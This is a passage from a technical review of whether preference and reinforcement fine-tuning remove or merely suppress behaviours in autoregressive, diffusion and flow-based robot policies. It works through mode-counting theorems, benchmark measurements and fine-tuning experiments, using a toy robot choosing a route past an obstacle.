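Late tokens are also numerous. In a 100-token response with five early tokens, the bound on the combined gradient of the other 95 falls below $C$ only if each has a probability above 99.994%. With a sharper bound, 99.5% is enough. The matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so its norm is at most the sum of its diagonal entries, which is below $2\epsilon$. The gradient therefore shrinks at least in proportion to $\epsilon$, not just to its square root.

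A further limit concerns the length of training. Lyu and colleagues extend the result from the first gradient step to $K$ steps, but they require a step size of

$$\eta\le\frac{\sqrt{\epsilon_0+\varepsilon_2}-\sqrt{\epsilon_0}}{\alpha K G},$$

where $\epsilon_0$ is the initial value of $\epsilon$, $\varepsilon_2$ is the change they tolerate in the late tokens' probabilities, $G$ bounds the gradient of the loss, and $\alpha$ is at least $C/\sqrt2$. More steps require smaller steps, so the total distance the weights travel has a fixed limit. With $\epsilon_0=0.01$ and $\varepsilon_2=0.1$, that limit is at most $0.33/C$. If the first token's logits are no more sensitive to the weights than the later ones, its probabilities can change by at most 0.16 over this distance. On the same scale, replacing one certain token with another is a change of 1.41. The theorem thus can't cover training that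 reverses the first token, unless that token is much more sensitive. With the sharper bound and very small steps, the weights could travel $1.2/C$ and the first token could change by up to 0.6. The argument is sound for nearly certain tokens and modest amounts of training, but it doesn't establish that real preference training leaves late tokens alone.

A simpler reason a continuation might survive is the objective itself. All right-hand routes earn the same reward, so they keep their original proportions under the formula for $\pi^*$. Once the first command is "right", the ideal policy therefore continues exactly as the reference policy did. This reasoning needs no assumption about gradients and applies to every architecture.

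The ideal policy behaves differently if the robot can still turn back. Suppose that after starting right, the reference policy switches to the left once in 1,000 runs, and that switching earns the full reward. At $\beta=0.1$, the ideal policy would switch 96% of the time. If the preference pairs contain only routes that go entirely left or entirely right, training on them does little to teach the policy to switch. The training data may therefore leave a late part of a response unchanged.

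*ShallowDefend* (2026) supports this reading. It trains an autoregressive model to write an assessment and then a decision token that controls the rest of the response. The divergence between the trained model and its unaligned counterpart spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision token and then faded. Alignment training therefore doesn't have to change an autoregressive policy mainly at its first tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) instead attributes weak late gradients to the longer chains of dependence behind later tokens, which dilute the learning signal. If that is right, a model should be slow to learn a late decision token even when its outcome is open. The peak in *ShallowDefend* fits Lyu and colleagues' explanation better, although divergence measures the result of training and not the gradients that produced it.

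### Commitment during denoising

Diffusion policies also commit to a behavior partway through generation. Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, study this with a procedure that works for autoregressive, diffusion and flow-matching models. They take a finished output, destroy some of its information, let the model regenerate what is missing, and check whether a chosen feature survives. For text, they cut off the last tokens, and for an image they would add noise. Features often become fixed within a few steps, called a critical window. They prove, without assuming any particular shape for the distribution, that such windows arise when generation narrows from a larger group of possible outputs to a smaller one.

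The robot's two routes show what happens to a rare mode. Blend a right-hand route at +1 with noise $z$ as in flow training, which gives $x=t+(1-t)z$. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that $x$ came from a right-hand route are

$$\log\frac{P(\text{right}\mid x)}{P(\text{left}\mid x)}=\frac{2tx}{(1-t)^2}+\log\frac{\pi(\text{right})}{\pi(\text{left})}.$$

In the central case, $z=0$ and so $x=t$. At $t=0.5$, a reference policy that goes right 40% of the time has an 83% probability of finishing this route on the right. Ideal training that reduces the right-hand route to 1.2% lowers this probability to 8%. At $t=0.7$, the probability is 99.997% before training and 99.8% after. These figures assume a diffusion policy that adds fresh noise as it continues.

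Ideal suppression therefore changes the network's predictions strongly in the early and middle denoising steps and hardly at all in the late ones. Alignment can be shallow in this sense even when a policy doesn't generate tokens. Given a mostly denoised right-hand route, the policy will finish it, just as an autoregressive policy may finish a path whose first tokens veer right.

Preference training could depart from this ideal. The diffusion version of the DPO loss falls when the network gets worse at denoising rejected outputs, at any noise level sampled in training. Training can therefore damage the late steps too, which the ideal policy would leave almost unchanged. The robot might then begin a right-hand route and fail to complete it properly. No theorem comparable to Lyu and colleagues' establishes which denoising steps preference training changes most.

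### Modes as regions of noise

The variety in a flow-based policy's actions comes from the random noise it starts from, as Jia, An and colleagues point out in *MARS Policy* (2026). For a fixed observation, each mode corresponds to a region of noise inputs, and the mode's probability is the probability of drawing noise from that region.

Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, derive a limit on the number of such regions. Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the whole sampler, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two noise inputs. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest distance between two modes in the space of actions. Their Proposition 2 bounds the number $N$ of modes that each have a probability above $\tau$:

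$$N\le 1+\left\lfloor\frac{2\big(\sqrt{2\pi}\,|\Phi^{-1}(\tau)|+1\big)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\tau}\cdot\frac{L}{\Delta}\right\rfloor.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In the proof, two noise inputs that lead to different modes must lie at least $\Delta/L$ apart, because the sampler can stretch the distance between them by at most a factor of $L$. The region of inputs leading to each mode can therefore grow by $\Delta/(2L)$ on all sides without overlapping another. A theorem about Gaussian distributions gives the least probability that each enlarged region can have, and the probabilities of all the enlarged regions can add up to at most one.

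The final bound is very loose. At $\tau=0.01$, the factor in front of $L/\Delta$ is about 545. At most 99 modes can each have a probability above 1%, so the bound adds no restriction unless $L/\Delta$ is below about 0.18. An earlier line of the proof gives a tighter bound, $N\le 1/\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\tau)+\Delta/2L)$. Datres and colleagues measured $L/\Delta=1.67$ in one task, which had 16 modes. For that value, the final bound allows up to 911 modes and the tighter one allows up to 46.

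The bound applies to the sampler as a whole. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022) proved a related result in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* for models that turn noise into an output with a single network. In their experiments, diffusion models reproduced several modes even though the Lipschitz constant of the trained network stayed relatively small. This is possible because a diffusion model applies its network many times, and ten steps that each double a distance stretch it about a thousandfold. Keeping the network smooth may therefore restrict a sampler with many steps much less than one with a single step.

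Their formula also bears on rare modes. For two normally distributed modes with centers $m_1$ and $m_2$, common spread $\sigma$ and probabilities $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, a sampler that reproduces both exactly needs

$$L\ge\sigma\exp\left[\frac{\|m_2-m_1\|^2}{8\sigma^2}-\frac{(\Phi^{-1}(\lambda))^2}{2}\right].$$

With the robot's routes at −1 and +1 and a spread of 0.3, the minimum is 78 if the routes are equally common and 6 if the right-hand route has a probability of 1.2%. By this measure a rare mode is easier to hold than a common one, so smoothness alone is no reason to expect a suppressed route to disappear.

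### Bridges between modes

A sampler that changes gradually with the noise can't jump from one mode to another. Between two regions there must be noise inputs that produce something in between, which for the robot may mean driving into the obstacle. Datres and colleagues call these areas bridges. If $B$ is the probability of landing outside every mode, they show that

$$L\,B\ge(N-1)\,\frac{\Delta}{2}\,\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big),$$

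where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The sampler must either be steep or waste some of its noise on invalid actions. With 16 modes above 1% and $L/\Delta=1.67$, at least 12% of outputs must be invalid.

The number of sampling steps affects how steep the sampler is. Suppose the obstacle fills the space between −0.5 and 0.5, and the robot is guided by a perfectly trained flow network sampled in equal Euler steps. The table gives the collision rate for a policy whose routes are equally common, and the rate of right-hand passes for a policy that should pass on the right 1.2% of the time.

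| Sampling steps | Collisions, equal routes | Right-hand passes, correct rate 1.2% |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 | 42% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 12% | 0.14% |
| 4 | 4% | 0.37% |
| Exact flow | 0% | 1.2% |

The rates differ although the weights stay the same. Someone who tests the robot with two steps would see it pass on the right about once in 10,000 runs and might conclude that training had nearly removed that route, but the robot would take it more often with more steps.

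Datres and colleagues tested their theory on four navigation tasks, each with 1,000 demonstrations. The policy received one image of the scene and planned a complete 60-point path that it couldn't correct later. In Circle, two curved routes lead around obstacles. Sequential has two left-or-right choices in a row, which gives four routes. Radial has 16 goals around a shared starting point, and Corridor has 16 passages between a shared start and finish. A run counted as successful if the path avoided obstacles, ended near a valid endpoint and wasn't much shorter than the demonstrated paths.

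To find bridges, they chose pairs of noise inputs that led to different valid routes and tested 101 evenly spaced points on the straight line between them. They estimated steepness from how much the path changed between the last valid point of one route and the first valid point of the next. The results for the flow-based policy were:

| Task | Routes | Estimated $L/\Delta$ | Invalid points on the lines | Successful runs |
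|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Circle | 2 | 7.92 | 0% | 100% |
| Sequential | 4 | 17.65 | 0.1% | 99% |
| Radial | 16 | 2.63 | 53% | 47% |
| Corridor | 16 | 1.67 | 59% | 41% |

The paper's main text gives somewhat lower invalid shares, 46% for Radial and 55% for Corridor. A diffusion policy with a deterministic sampler showed the same pattern. In both kinds of policy, sharper transitions went with fewer invalid points and more successes, as the theory predicts.

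The support is weaker than it appears in the table. The tasks with low estimates are also the ones with 16 routes, so they differ from the other tasks in more than steepness. In Circle, the route changed between neighboring test points, so a finer grid might have revealed a much steeper sampler. The share of invalid points on selected lines is also a different quantity from $B$, the probability of an invalid output under ordinary sampling.

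Another policy in the same study encodes each path as a combination of discrete codes, so it has no continuous noise to bridge. It still succeeded in only 52% of runs on both Radial and Corridor, so bridges can't fully explain the failures. None of these experiments included an autoregressive policy or preference fine-tuning, and the demonstrated routes were equally common. Datres and colleagues acknowledge that their bound describes a structural limit and does not predict what training will find.

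### A small shift in a rare route

A toy example compares the two ways of holding a rare route. Suppose a flow-based robot goes right whenever a single standard normal noise input exceeds a threshold. To lower the probability of going right from 40% to 1.2%, training raises the threshold from 0.25 to 2.26. In an autoregressive robot, the first token determines the route, and the same change in probability lowers the log-odds of "right" from −0.41 to −4.41.

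Now the robot meets a fallen tree, and the unfamiliar scene undoes a quarter of each change. The threshold moves back by 0.5, so the flow-based robot goes to the right about 4% of the time. The log-odds rise by 1, so the autoregressive robot goes to the right about 3.2% of the time. Real policies have many noise inputs, and the region of noise that sends the robot to the right could have a more complicated shape. If the boundary of such a region moves outward by 0.5 everywhere, its probability still rises from 1.2% to at least about 4%, because a region defined by a simple threshold grows least.

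The difference between 4% and 3.2% doesn't show that the autoregressive robot is safer. The flow-based robot's threshold shift is measured in standard deviations of the noise and the autoregressive robot's shift in log-odds, so the same tree need not undo the same fraction of both. If the threshold moved by only 0.25 standard deviations, the flow-based robot would go right 2.2% of the time, less often than the autoregressive one.

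The choice of units matters less to how strongly a shift affects even rarer behavior. If training had reduced the right-hand route to once in 33,000 runs, moving the threshold by 0.5 would make it about seven times as common, whereas a log-odds shift of 1 would make it less than three times as common, much as it did at 1.2%. The same threshold movement increases a rarer mode by a larger factor, although a very rare mode's threshold might also be harder to move.

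If the flow-based robot's sampler needs a strip of noise 0.5 wide to bridge the left and right routes, and this strip lies just below the threshold of 2.26, the robot hits the obstacle in about 2.7% of runs, more than twice as often as it passes on the right. An increase in collisions could then be the more visible sign that the suppressed route is returning. The autoregressive robot has no such strip between its two first tokens, though it can still choose a bad command later.

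Unless someone chooses the noise or writes the first token, any change in how often the rare behavior appears depends on how far a new scene or further training moves the threshold or the log-odds, and neither theory predicts that distance.

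## Measurements of how many modes trained robot policies have

In the toy example, the flow-based robot took the right-hand route when its noise input came from a particular region. Many trained robot policies may have no such region. On the most widely used benchmarks, flow-based policies mostly produce one kind of action for each observation, whatever noise they start from. This matters because representing several modes was a main reason for building diffusion and flow-based robot policies.

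### Flow and regression on the same networks

Pan and colleagues compared flow-based and regression policies on 28 common imitation-learning benchmarks. They argue that earlier comparisons favored generative policies by giving them better networks. To remove this advantage, they turned each flow network into a regression policy by fixing its noise input and time at zero and training it to output the action directly. They did this with three networks of about 20 million parameters each and with π0, a large pretrained robot model they fine-tuned on the 130 tasks of the LIBERO benchmark.

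With matched networks, flow policies beat regression policies by more than 5% on only a handful of tasks. These tasks demand precision. In Tool-Hang, for example, a robot arm has to insert one part into another. Push-T, a block-pushing task often cited as having several modes, showed no large gap.

Success rates don't measure how many modes a policy has, because a policy that always takes one good route can succeed as often as a policy that uses two. Pan and colleagues therefore sampled many actions for the same observation, at moments when several actions seemed equally good. In Push-T, they placed the robot on the symmetry axis of the block. In Kitchen, where a robot arm completes several subtasks in any order, they used the starting position. In Tool-Hang, they used the moment before insertion, when human demonstrators had paused for varying lengths of time. The actions formed a single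 cluster in all three cases, and in Push-T every planned path went to the same side.

The Push-T result conflicts with the earlier report by Chi and colleagues that a diffusion policy went left and right about equally often. The two groups trained different kinds of policies, and details of training may also affect the outcome. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) studies how diffusion policies lose modes after learning from balanced demonstrations, with 50 runs per trained policy on Push-T. Changing how training pairs noise with demonstrated actions made behavior more balanced on Push-T and other tasks. Since the demonstrations contained both modes, the loss of one comes at least partly from training.

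Pan and colleagues also ran the flow-based policy with the noise input set to zero, with random noise, and with its actions averaged over 64 random noise inputs.

| Action used | Push-T | Kitchen | Tool-Hang |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| From zero noise | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| From random noise | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Mean of 64 actions | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.76 |

If a policy passed an obstacle on the left and right equally often, its mean action would steer into the obstacle. The small losses in the bottom row suggest that this rarely happened. But the test cannot detect rare modes. If the routes are at −1 and +1 and the obstacle lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean action clears the obstacle on the left as long as the policy goes right less than 25% of the time. If preference training had reduced a route to 1.2% of the time, that route would move the mean by only 0.024.

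Pan and colleagues also removed any variety from the demonstrations. They ran a trained flow-based policy with zero noise, recorded its successful runs, and trained new policies on them. Flow still beat regression, with 72% success against 64%, so multiple modes in the data can't fully explain its advantage. On the original human demonstrations, the rates were 78% and 58%, so the gap shrank from 20 points to 8, more than the "slight narrowing" that Pan and colleagues describe. Hidden variety in the human data could explain part of the change, but actions recorded from one neural network may also be easier for another to copy.

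### A generative policy with one action

To find out where the remaining advantage comes from, Pan and colleagues built the minimal iterative policy, or MIP, which refines a first guess once. Training minimizes

$$\mathbb E\big[\|\pi_\theta(o,0,0)-a\|^2+\|\pi_\theta(o,\,0.9a+0.1z,\,0.9)-a\|^2\big],$$

where $o$ is the observation, $a$ the demonstrated action and $z$ random noise. The last argument tells the network which step it is performing. The first step learns to predict the action from the observation alone, and the second from the observation plus a slightly noisy copy of the answer. When the robot runs, the policy has no such copy and uses its own first guess instead:

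$$\hat a_0=\pi_\theta(o,0,0),\qquad \hat a=\pi_\theta(o,\,0.9\,\hat a_0,\,0.9).$$

There is no noise at this stage, so MIP gives one action per observation. It still performed about as well as flow. On Tool-Hang with one of the networks, MIP succeeded 74% of the time, flow 66% and regression 46%. On LIBERO's long tasks, the rates were 82.2%, 81.6% and 78.0%. On Tool-Hang, a two-step policy trained without noise succeeded 33% of the time, and a one-step policy trained with noise 54%. Pan and colleagues conclude that flow's advantage comes from combining training noise with repeated, supervised correction. *OGPO* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning generative policies, describes MIP as the simplest generative policy that keeps flow's performance benefits, so a policy can count as generative even if it has only one mode.

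In the two-route example, such a policy can avoid the average. If 60% of demonstrations go left (−1) and 40% go right (+1), a perfect regression policy outputs −0.2 and hits the obstacle. MIP's first step also outputs −0.2, but its second step treats $0.9\times(-0.2)=-0.18$ as a noisy copy of either −1 or +1. By Bayes' rule, −1 is more likely by a factor of over $10^{14}$, so the robot goes left every time. A real network would have to extrapolate, because inputs near −0.18 almost never occur in training. With an even split, the first step would output 0 and the second step couldn't correct it.

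### Behavior on unfamiliar observations

Flow, MIP and regression had similar errors on held-out demonstrations. They differed when the robot strayed from the demonstrated states. Pan and colleagues slightly disturbed the demonstrated actions in simulation, which moved the robot into unfamiliar but reachable states, and measured how closely the policy's next action matched what experts had done nearby. If the columns of $A$ are the demonstrated actions at the nearest training states, the measure is

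$$\min_c\|a-Ac\|,$$

the distance from the predicted action $a$ to the closest weighted combination of those actions. On Tool-Hang, flow and MIP scored lower than regression. Pan and colleagues call this tendency manifold adherence and have no explanation for why it is stronger in these policies.

Manifold adherence might help a robot recover from small errors, but it doesn't favor the behavior that people prefer. If a robot meets a fallen tree and the demonstrations in similar scenes include right-hand routes, a right-hand route counts as fully adherent, even if preference training had suppressed it around cones. Driving straight ahead also counts as adherent, because 0 is an equally weighted combination of −1 and +1. The measure therefore can't distinguish a policy that picks a route from one that averages them. Pan and colleagues measured adherence only after imitation learning and leave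 open whether the benefits of MIP's recipe persist under reinforcement learning.

*Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025) makes the stronger claim that a diffusion policy works like a lookup table, finding the training image most similar to the current one and replaying its actions. Even when the input was a picture of a cat or a dog, the policy output an action sequence from its training data. Pan and colleagues doubt that this explains success on precise tasks, because a nearest-neighbor policy succeeded at most 12% of the time on Tool-Hang. But that policy blended the actions of five neighbors, so it is a poor substitute for a network that replays one sequence chosen by learned similarity. If the lookup account is right and fine-tuning changes the stored response only for images like those in the preference pairs, a sufficiently different image could make the policy replay a demonstrated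 behavior that people had rejected, though neither study tested this.

### Counting modes in the demonstrations

A policy that imitates its data is unlikely to show several modes if the data contain only one. Datres and colleagues estimated how many modes robot datasets contain. For a chosen state, they collected similar states from other demonstrations of the same task, at most one per demonstration, and the 10 or 30 actions that followed each. They compressed each action sequence to two numbers and fitted a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the states and actions together. The mixture gave them the distribution of actions at the chosen state, so that differences between neighboring states weren't counted as different choices at one state. They then drew 4,096 samples from this distribution, moved each uphill to the nearest peak of the density, and counted the peaks reached by at least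 2.5% of the samples.

On the four navigation tasks with known routes, the method gave 2.00, 4.00, 15.97 and 15.92 modes, where the correct numbers were 2, 4, 16 and 16. The averages for robot datasets were much lower:

| Dataset | Modes in the next 10 actions | Modes in the next 30 actions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Push-T | 1.068 | 1.005 |
| LIBERO | 1.014 | 1.027 |
| Meta-World | 1.037 | 1.067 |
| BlockPush | 1.136 | 1.164 |
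| Kitchen | 1.143 | 1.231 |
| Tissue grasping | 1.468 | 2.267 |

The estimated number of modes depends on the length of the time window. Two routes around an obstacle may begin with the same straight stretch, so a short window contains one mode and a longer one contains two. This pattern is clearest in tissue grasping, where the estimate of 2.267 is slightly higher than the two strategies the demonstrators used.

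The average number of modes can be close to one even if a policy has a real choice in some states. Kitchen's average of 1.231 would result if 23% of states had two modes and the rest had one, and Push-T's 1.068 if about 7% had two. Datres and colleagues acknowledge that the ambiguity may be concentrated at starting points and junctions. Jia and colleagues make the same observation about robot tasks in general and designed their policy to use random noise mainly at such points. A robot that chooses a side once and then follows it for a minute would have an average close to one, yet all the preference training might be about that one choice.

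Tissue grasping was the only task with a physical robot. A surgical instrument had to grasp bowel tissue in a model abdomen on either side of a sensitive region while avoiding the region itself. Datres and colleagues recorded 45 demonstrations for each side. Their regression policy averaged the two modes and grasped the sensitive region between them in all 20 trials. The flow-based policy succeeded in 19 of 20 trials and used both sides about equally often. A third policy, which encodes its choice in a hidden variable, had collapsed to one side but still succeeded in 17 of 20, so losing a mode reduced success little, if at all.

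On the simulated benchmarks, regression often matched or beat flow. It succeeded in 93.6% of LIBERO runs against 92.3% for flow, and in 57.7% of Meta-World runs against 34.1%. Flow did better on Push-T, where the overlap between the block and its target made up 83% of their combined area, compared with 72% for regression. These differences probably come more from training than from the number of modes.

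### Why policies keep one mode per observation

A dataset can contain only one action per observation even when the demonstrator uses several strategies. Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, trace this to the usual way of recording demonstrations. Each moment of a recorded run yields one training example, which pairs what the robot had just observed with what the demonstrator did next. With cameras or many sensors, exactly the same observation almost never occurs twice. The data therefore fit a demonstrator who chooses at random just as well as one who always does the same thing in a given situation but switches abruptly between similar situations.

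A large diffusion network that trains long enough on little data learns the second description, because it memorizes the recorded action for each observation. Let $\pi_E$ be the demonstrator's distribution of actions at one observation, $\hat P_k$ the $k$ actions recorded there and $\pi_\theta$ the policy's distribution. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ measures how far one must move probability, on average, to turn one distribution into another. The triangle inequality gives

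$$\big|W_1(\pi_\theta,\pi_E)-W_1(\hat P_k,\pi_E)\big|\le W_1(\pi_\theta,\hat P_k).$$

If the policy reproduces its recordings closely, the right-hand side is small, and the policy is about as far from the demonstrator as the recordings are. For a demonstrator who goes to −1 or +1 with equal probability, a single recording is at a distance of 1, and a set of ten recordings at the same observation is at an average distance of 0.25.

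Chew Chia and colleagues tested this on an artificial task with four equally likely modes, where only one of the 16 observation dimensions mattered. They trained diffusion policies on 1,000 observation-action pairs, with 1, 10 or 100 actions per observation. With one action per observation, the policy's valid actions all fell into a single mode, and drawing 100 samples instead of 10 revealed almost no others. With 100 actions per observation, the policy spread its probability evenly over all four modes. The single-action policy also kept to one action on new observations, no matter how far they were from the training data.

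This limit came from the amount of data, not the diffusion architecture. With 100,000 pairs, the policy trained on one action per observation matched the others, because it learned from neighboring observations that several actions were possible. Pan and colleagues also attribute the missing modes to sparse data. A Kitchen observation has 30 numbers, so even if each could take only two values, there would be about a billion combinations, and the dataset has only 566 demonstrations. A tissue-grasping observation has four numbers, which gives 16 combinations for 90 demonstrations. By this crude count, the tissue-grasping data is much denser. That may help explain why regression failed so badly there, since conflicting actions at nearly the same observation force it to average.

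The same pattern appeared in a simulated truck-unloading task. Chew Chia and colleagues trained one diffusion policy on ordinary recordings and another on data in which they queried the demonstrator ten times at randomly chosen moments. Both datasets had 370,000 training samples. In one scene with four possible grasps, ten draws from the second policy reached three of them, while all ten from the first approached the same one. The first policy was more varied after 20,000 training steps than after 100,000. Two policies with the same architecture and data can therefore enter preference fine-tuning with different numbers of modes because one trained longer.

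### Variety over whole runs and in larger datasets

A policy with one mode per observation can still behave differently from run to run. In Kitchen, Pan and colleagues recorded 1,000 runs per policy and found that regression policies completed the subtasks in about as many different orders as flow policies. Datres and colleagues measured the variety of orders as entropy, which is higher when a policy spreads its runs more evenly over more orders. In the version of Kitchen without camera images, regression had an entropy of 3.43 bits and flow 3.08. A regression policy has no randomness of its own, so its variety must come from differences in the starting position or how the run unfolds.

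Small random errors can have the same effect. *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies* (2026) constructs a policy that draws each decision from a single Gaussian distribution, which has one peak. Across 128 runs from the same starting point, the policy passed an obstacle on the left in some and on the right in others, because its average movement amplified small deviations to either side. A robot policy of the same type packed food items in two different orders from the same start.

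This kind of variety can be very sensitive to the robot's position. Suppose each step multiplies the robot's sideways distance from the center line by 1.5 and adds a random error with a standard deviation of 10 centimeters. A robot that starts on the center line goes right half the time. One that starts 20 centimeters to the left goes right only 1.3% of the time, and that drop might look like the result of thorough preference training. But moving the robot back to the center would restore the right-hand route without any change to the policy, which has only one mode at each decision.

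Large mixed datasets could contain more modes than the benchmarks do, because different people and robots solve the same task differently. More data might also put conflicting actions close enough together for a policy to learn both, as in the artificial task with 100,000 pairs. But larger datasets usually cover more scenes, which keeps exact repetitions rare. LIBERO is only weak evidence on this question because its language instructions specify the task, which removes some of the ambiguity. Pan and colleagues, Datres and colleagues, and Chew Chia and colleagues all leave the question open for large-scale robot training.

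Generative policies can hold several modes when the task requires them. Jia and colleagues' flow-based policy kept all four routes in a navigation task, and *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) reports more than one mode at points midway between symmetric goals.

### Resurfacing without a second mode

If a policy has only one mode for an observation, no noise input can bring back a suppressed behavior there. A controller that searches the noise for a right-hand route would not find one, and the regions and bridges described in the previous section would not matter. The behavior could still return when the observation changes or after further training, but that could also happen in a regression policy, so the number of modes can't explain it.

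Suppose a robot has memorized "left" for some scenes with cones and "right" for others, and preference training changes "right" to "left" in the scenes it includes. The robot may still go right in a new scene that resembles one left out of that training. Which way it goes depends on which scenes the network treats as similar, and this may differ between generative and regression policies. When Pan and colleagues disturbed the robot slightly in Push-T, the regression policy's action changed about twice as much, relative to the size of the disturbance, as the flow-based policy's. The difference was smaller in Kitchen and Tool-Hang. Greater sensitivity could make a policy more likely to switch behaviors when the scene changes slightly, but the measurement doesn't show whether any of the changes in action were switches from one behavior to another.

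An experimenter testing whether modes affect resurfacing therefore has to show that the policy had several modes before fine-tuning. Runs from varied starting positions can't show this, because a deterministic policy can also take different routes from different starting positions. The experimenter has to hold the observation fixed and vary only the noise. A handful of draws is enough only to find common modes. It takes about 250 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing a route that the policy takes 1.2% of the time.

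## Experiments that fine-tune robot policies and count the remaining modes

Longhini and colleagues counted modes before and after fine-tuning. They pretrained diffusion policies on simulated tasks in which a program can recognize the mode of each run, then improved the policies by reinforcement learning. In Reach, a robot arm passes to either side of a bar and then touches a sphere. In Lift, it grips a peg from one of two sides and stands it upright. In Avoid, from the D3IL benchmark for varied robot behavior, the arm takes one of 24 routes past several obstacles to cross a finish line. A motion planner supplied 1,000 demonstrations per task. The reward measured progress on the task and did not mark any mode as unwanted, so any loss of modes was a side effect.

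### Three ways to fine-tune a generative policy

The most direct way to fine-tune a robot policy is to change its weights. Longhini and colleagues did this with two versions of DPPO, which treats each denoising step as a decision. One version generates an action in two denoising steps and trains both. The other uses the full chain of 20 steps and trains the last ten.

A corrective policy leaves the original weights alone. It is a small network that sees the state and the proposed action $a$ and adds a bounded correction:

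$$a^*=a+\lambda\,\Delta a.$$

If the frozen policy proposes +1 (right) and the correction can't exceed 0.3, the robot still steers right at that step. A small $\lambda$ therefore protects modes, although small corrections could add up over many steps and change the route.

Steering also keeps the policy's weights frozen but changes its noise input. The version that Longhini and colleagues adapt comes from *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025). A small network takes the state as input and chooses the noise that the policy would otherwise draw at random. In the earlier example of a robot that goes right when its noise input exceeds 0.25, a steering network that lowered every noise input by 2.01 would cut the share of right-hand routes from 40% to 1.2%. The denoising has to be nearly deterministic for this to work, because fresh noise at each step would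 erase the effect of the chosen noise. *LoRN* (2026) steers large robot models because updating billions of weights takes a lot of computation and risks eroding abilities from pretraining.

### What the measures count

Longhini and colleagues ran each policy 1,024 times and repeated the training with three random seeds. Let $K$ be the number of modes, $p_i$ the share of runs in mode $i$, and $\mathrm{SR}_i$ the success rate within those runs. Besides overall success, they report the mode-averaged success rate and the entropy,

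$$\mathrm{SR}_M=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathrm{SR}_i,\qquad H=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\log p_i,$$

and mode coverage, the number of modes with a success rate of at least 80%. The published entropies run from 0 for a single mode to 1 for equal use of all $K$.

Coverage does not measure how often a mode occurs. A route the policy takes in five of 1,024 runs counts as solved if four of the five succeed, while a common mode does not count if too few of its runs succeed. Before fine-tuning, the Reach policy used both sides about equally but succeeded in only 32% of runs, so its coverage was zero.

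Even 1,024 runs can miss a mode. If a route never appears in them, its true frequency could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence). The ideal robot with $\beta=0.1$ goes right 0.003% of the time, a hundredth of that bound.

### Modes left after reinforcement learning

In Reach, every method kept both modes and raised success to between 93% and 100%, but two-step weight changes lowered the average entropy from 0.99 to 0.66, with large differences between seeds. A single policy with an entropy of 0.66 would split about 83 to 17 between the two modes.

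In Lift, the corrective policy and both versions of weight changes ended with one solved mode and 99 to 100% success, but the other mode did not always disappear. With two-step weight changes, the entropy was 0.05, which in a single policy would mean that the rarer mode appeared about once in 180 runs. The mode-averaged success rate of 0.57 implies that this mode succeeded about 14% of the time, close to the 15% before fine-tuning. That estimate rests on only a handful of runs, but it is consistent with the mode becoming rare while its success rate stayed about the same. Steering used both modes almost equally. Each succeeded about 78% of the time, just below the threshold for counting as solved, so coverage alone would make steering look worse than it was.

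Avoid shows the largest losses. The last two columns give the results with a bonus for varied behavior, explained below.

| Policy | Success | Routes solved, of 24 | Entropy | Routes solved with bonus | Entropy with bonus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before fine-tuning | 94% | 20 | 0.63 | | |
| Weight changes, two steps | 100% | 6.3 | 0.13 | 9.7 | 0.57 |
| Weight changes, last 10 of 20 steps | 100% | 1 | 0.00 | not tested | |
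| Corrective policy | 98% | 1 | 0.00 | 7.3 | 0.53 |
| Steering | 100% | 2 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.58 |

Success rates don't reflect this loss of variety. Even the count of two routes solved by steering overstates the variety, because an entropy of 0.01 means that the main route accounted for about 99% of runs or more. Longhini and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning favored the shorter routes. With their discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 120 steps away is worth 18% less than one 100 steps away, so routes that succeed equally often can earn different returns.

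Policies trained on the same task can have different numbers of modes before fine-tuning. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) trained flow-based policies on camera images from 96 Avoid demonstrations, four for each of the 24 routes. After 40,000 training steps, its policy succeeded in 99.5% of 200 runs with the reference sampler, and its entropy was 0.000. This policy would have had almost no modes to lose in fine-tuning. The two studies differ in architecture, observations and number of demonstrations, so comparing them doesn't show which difference mattered.

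In a simpler test, a point starts at the center of a plane and moves to one of four evenly spaced goals. Longhini and colleagues pretrained a policy on all four, then rotated the goals around the center and fine-tuned the policy on the new reward. A 45-degree rotation puts each new goal halfway between two old ones. The table gives the number of goals solved, averaged over the seeds.

| Method | 22.5° | 45° | 22.5° with bonus | 45° with bonus |
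|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weight changes, two steps | 2.3 | 1.7 | 4 | 3 |
| Corrective policy | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Steering | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

Steering did worst because it can only choose among actions that the frozen policy already produces. The corrective policy did best without the bonus, the reverse of its result in Avoid, so no method preserves modes best in general. The policies trained on the rotated reward, so this experiment tests a mismatch between demonstrations and reward, not a change of conditions after training.

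The same pattern appeared with ANYmal, a simulated four-legged robot with four possible goals. The corrective policy solved 3.7 of them on average, while the other methods solved between 1 and 1.7. In Kitchen, the pretrained policy never completed the required three subtasks. Every plain method learned to complete them, and all settled on the same order: kettle, burner, light switch. Chance alone would probably have led different methods to different orders, so the reward or the pretrained policy must have favored this one.

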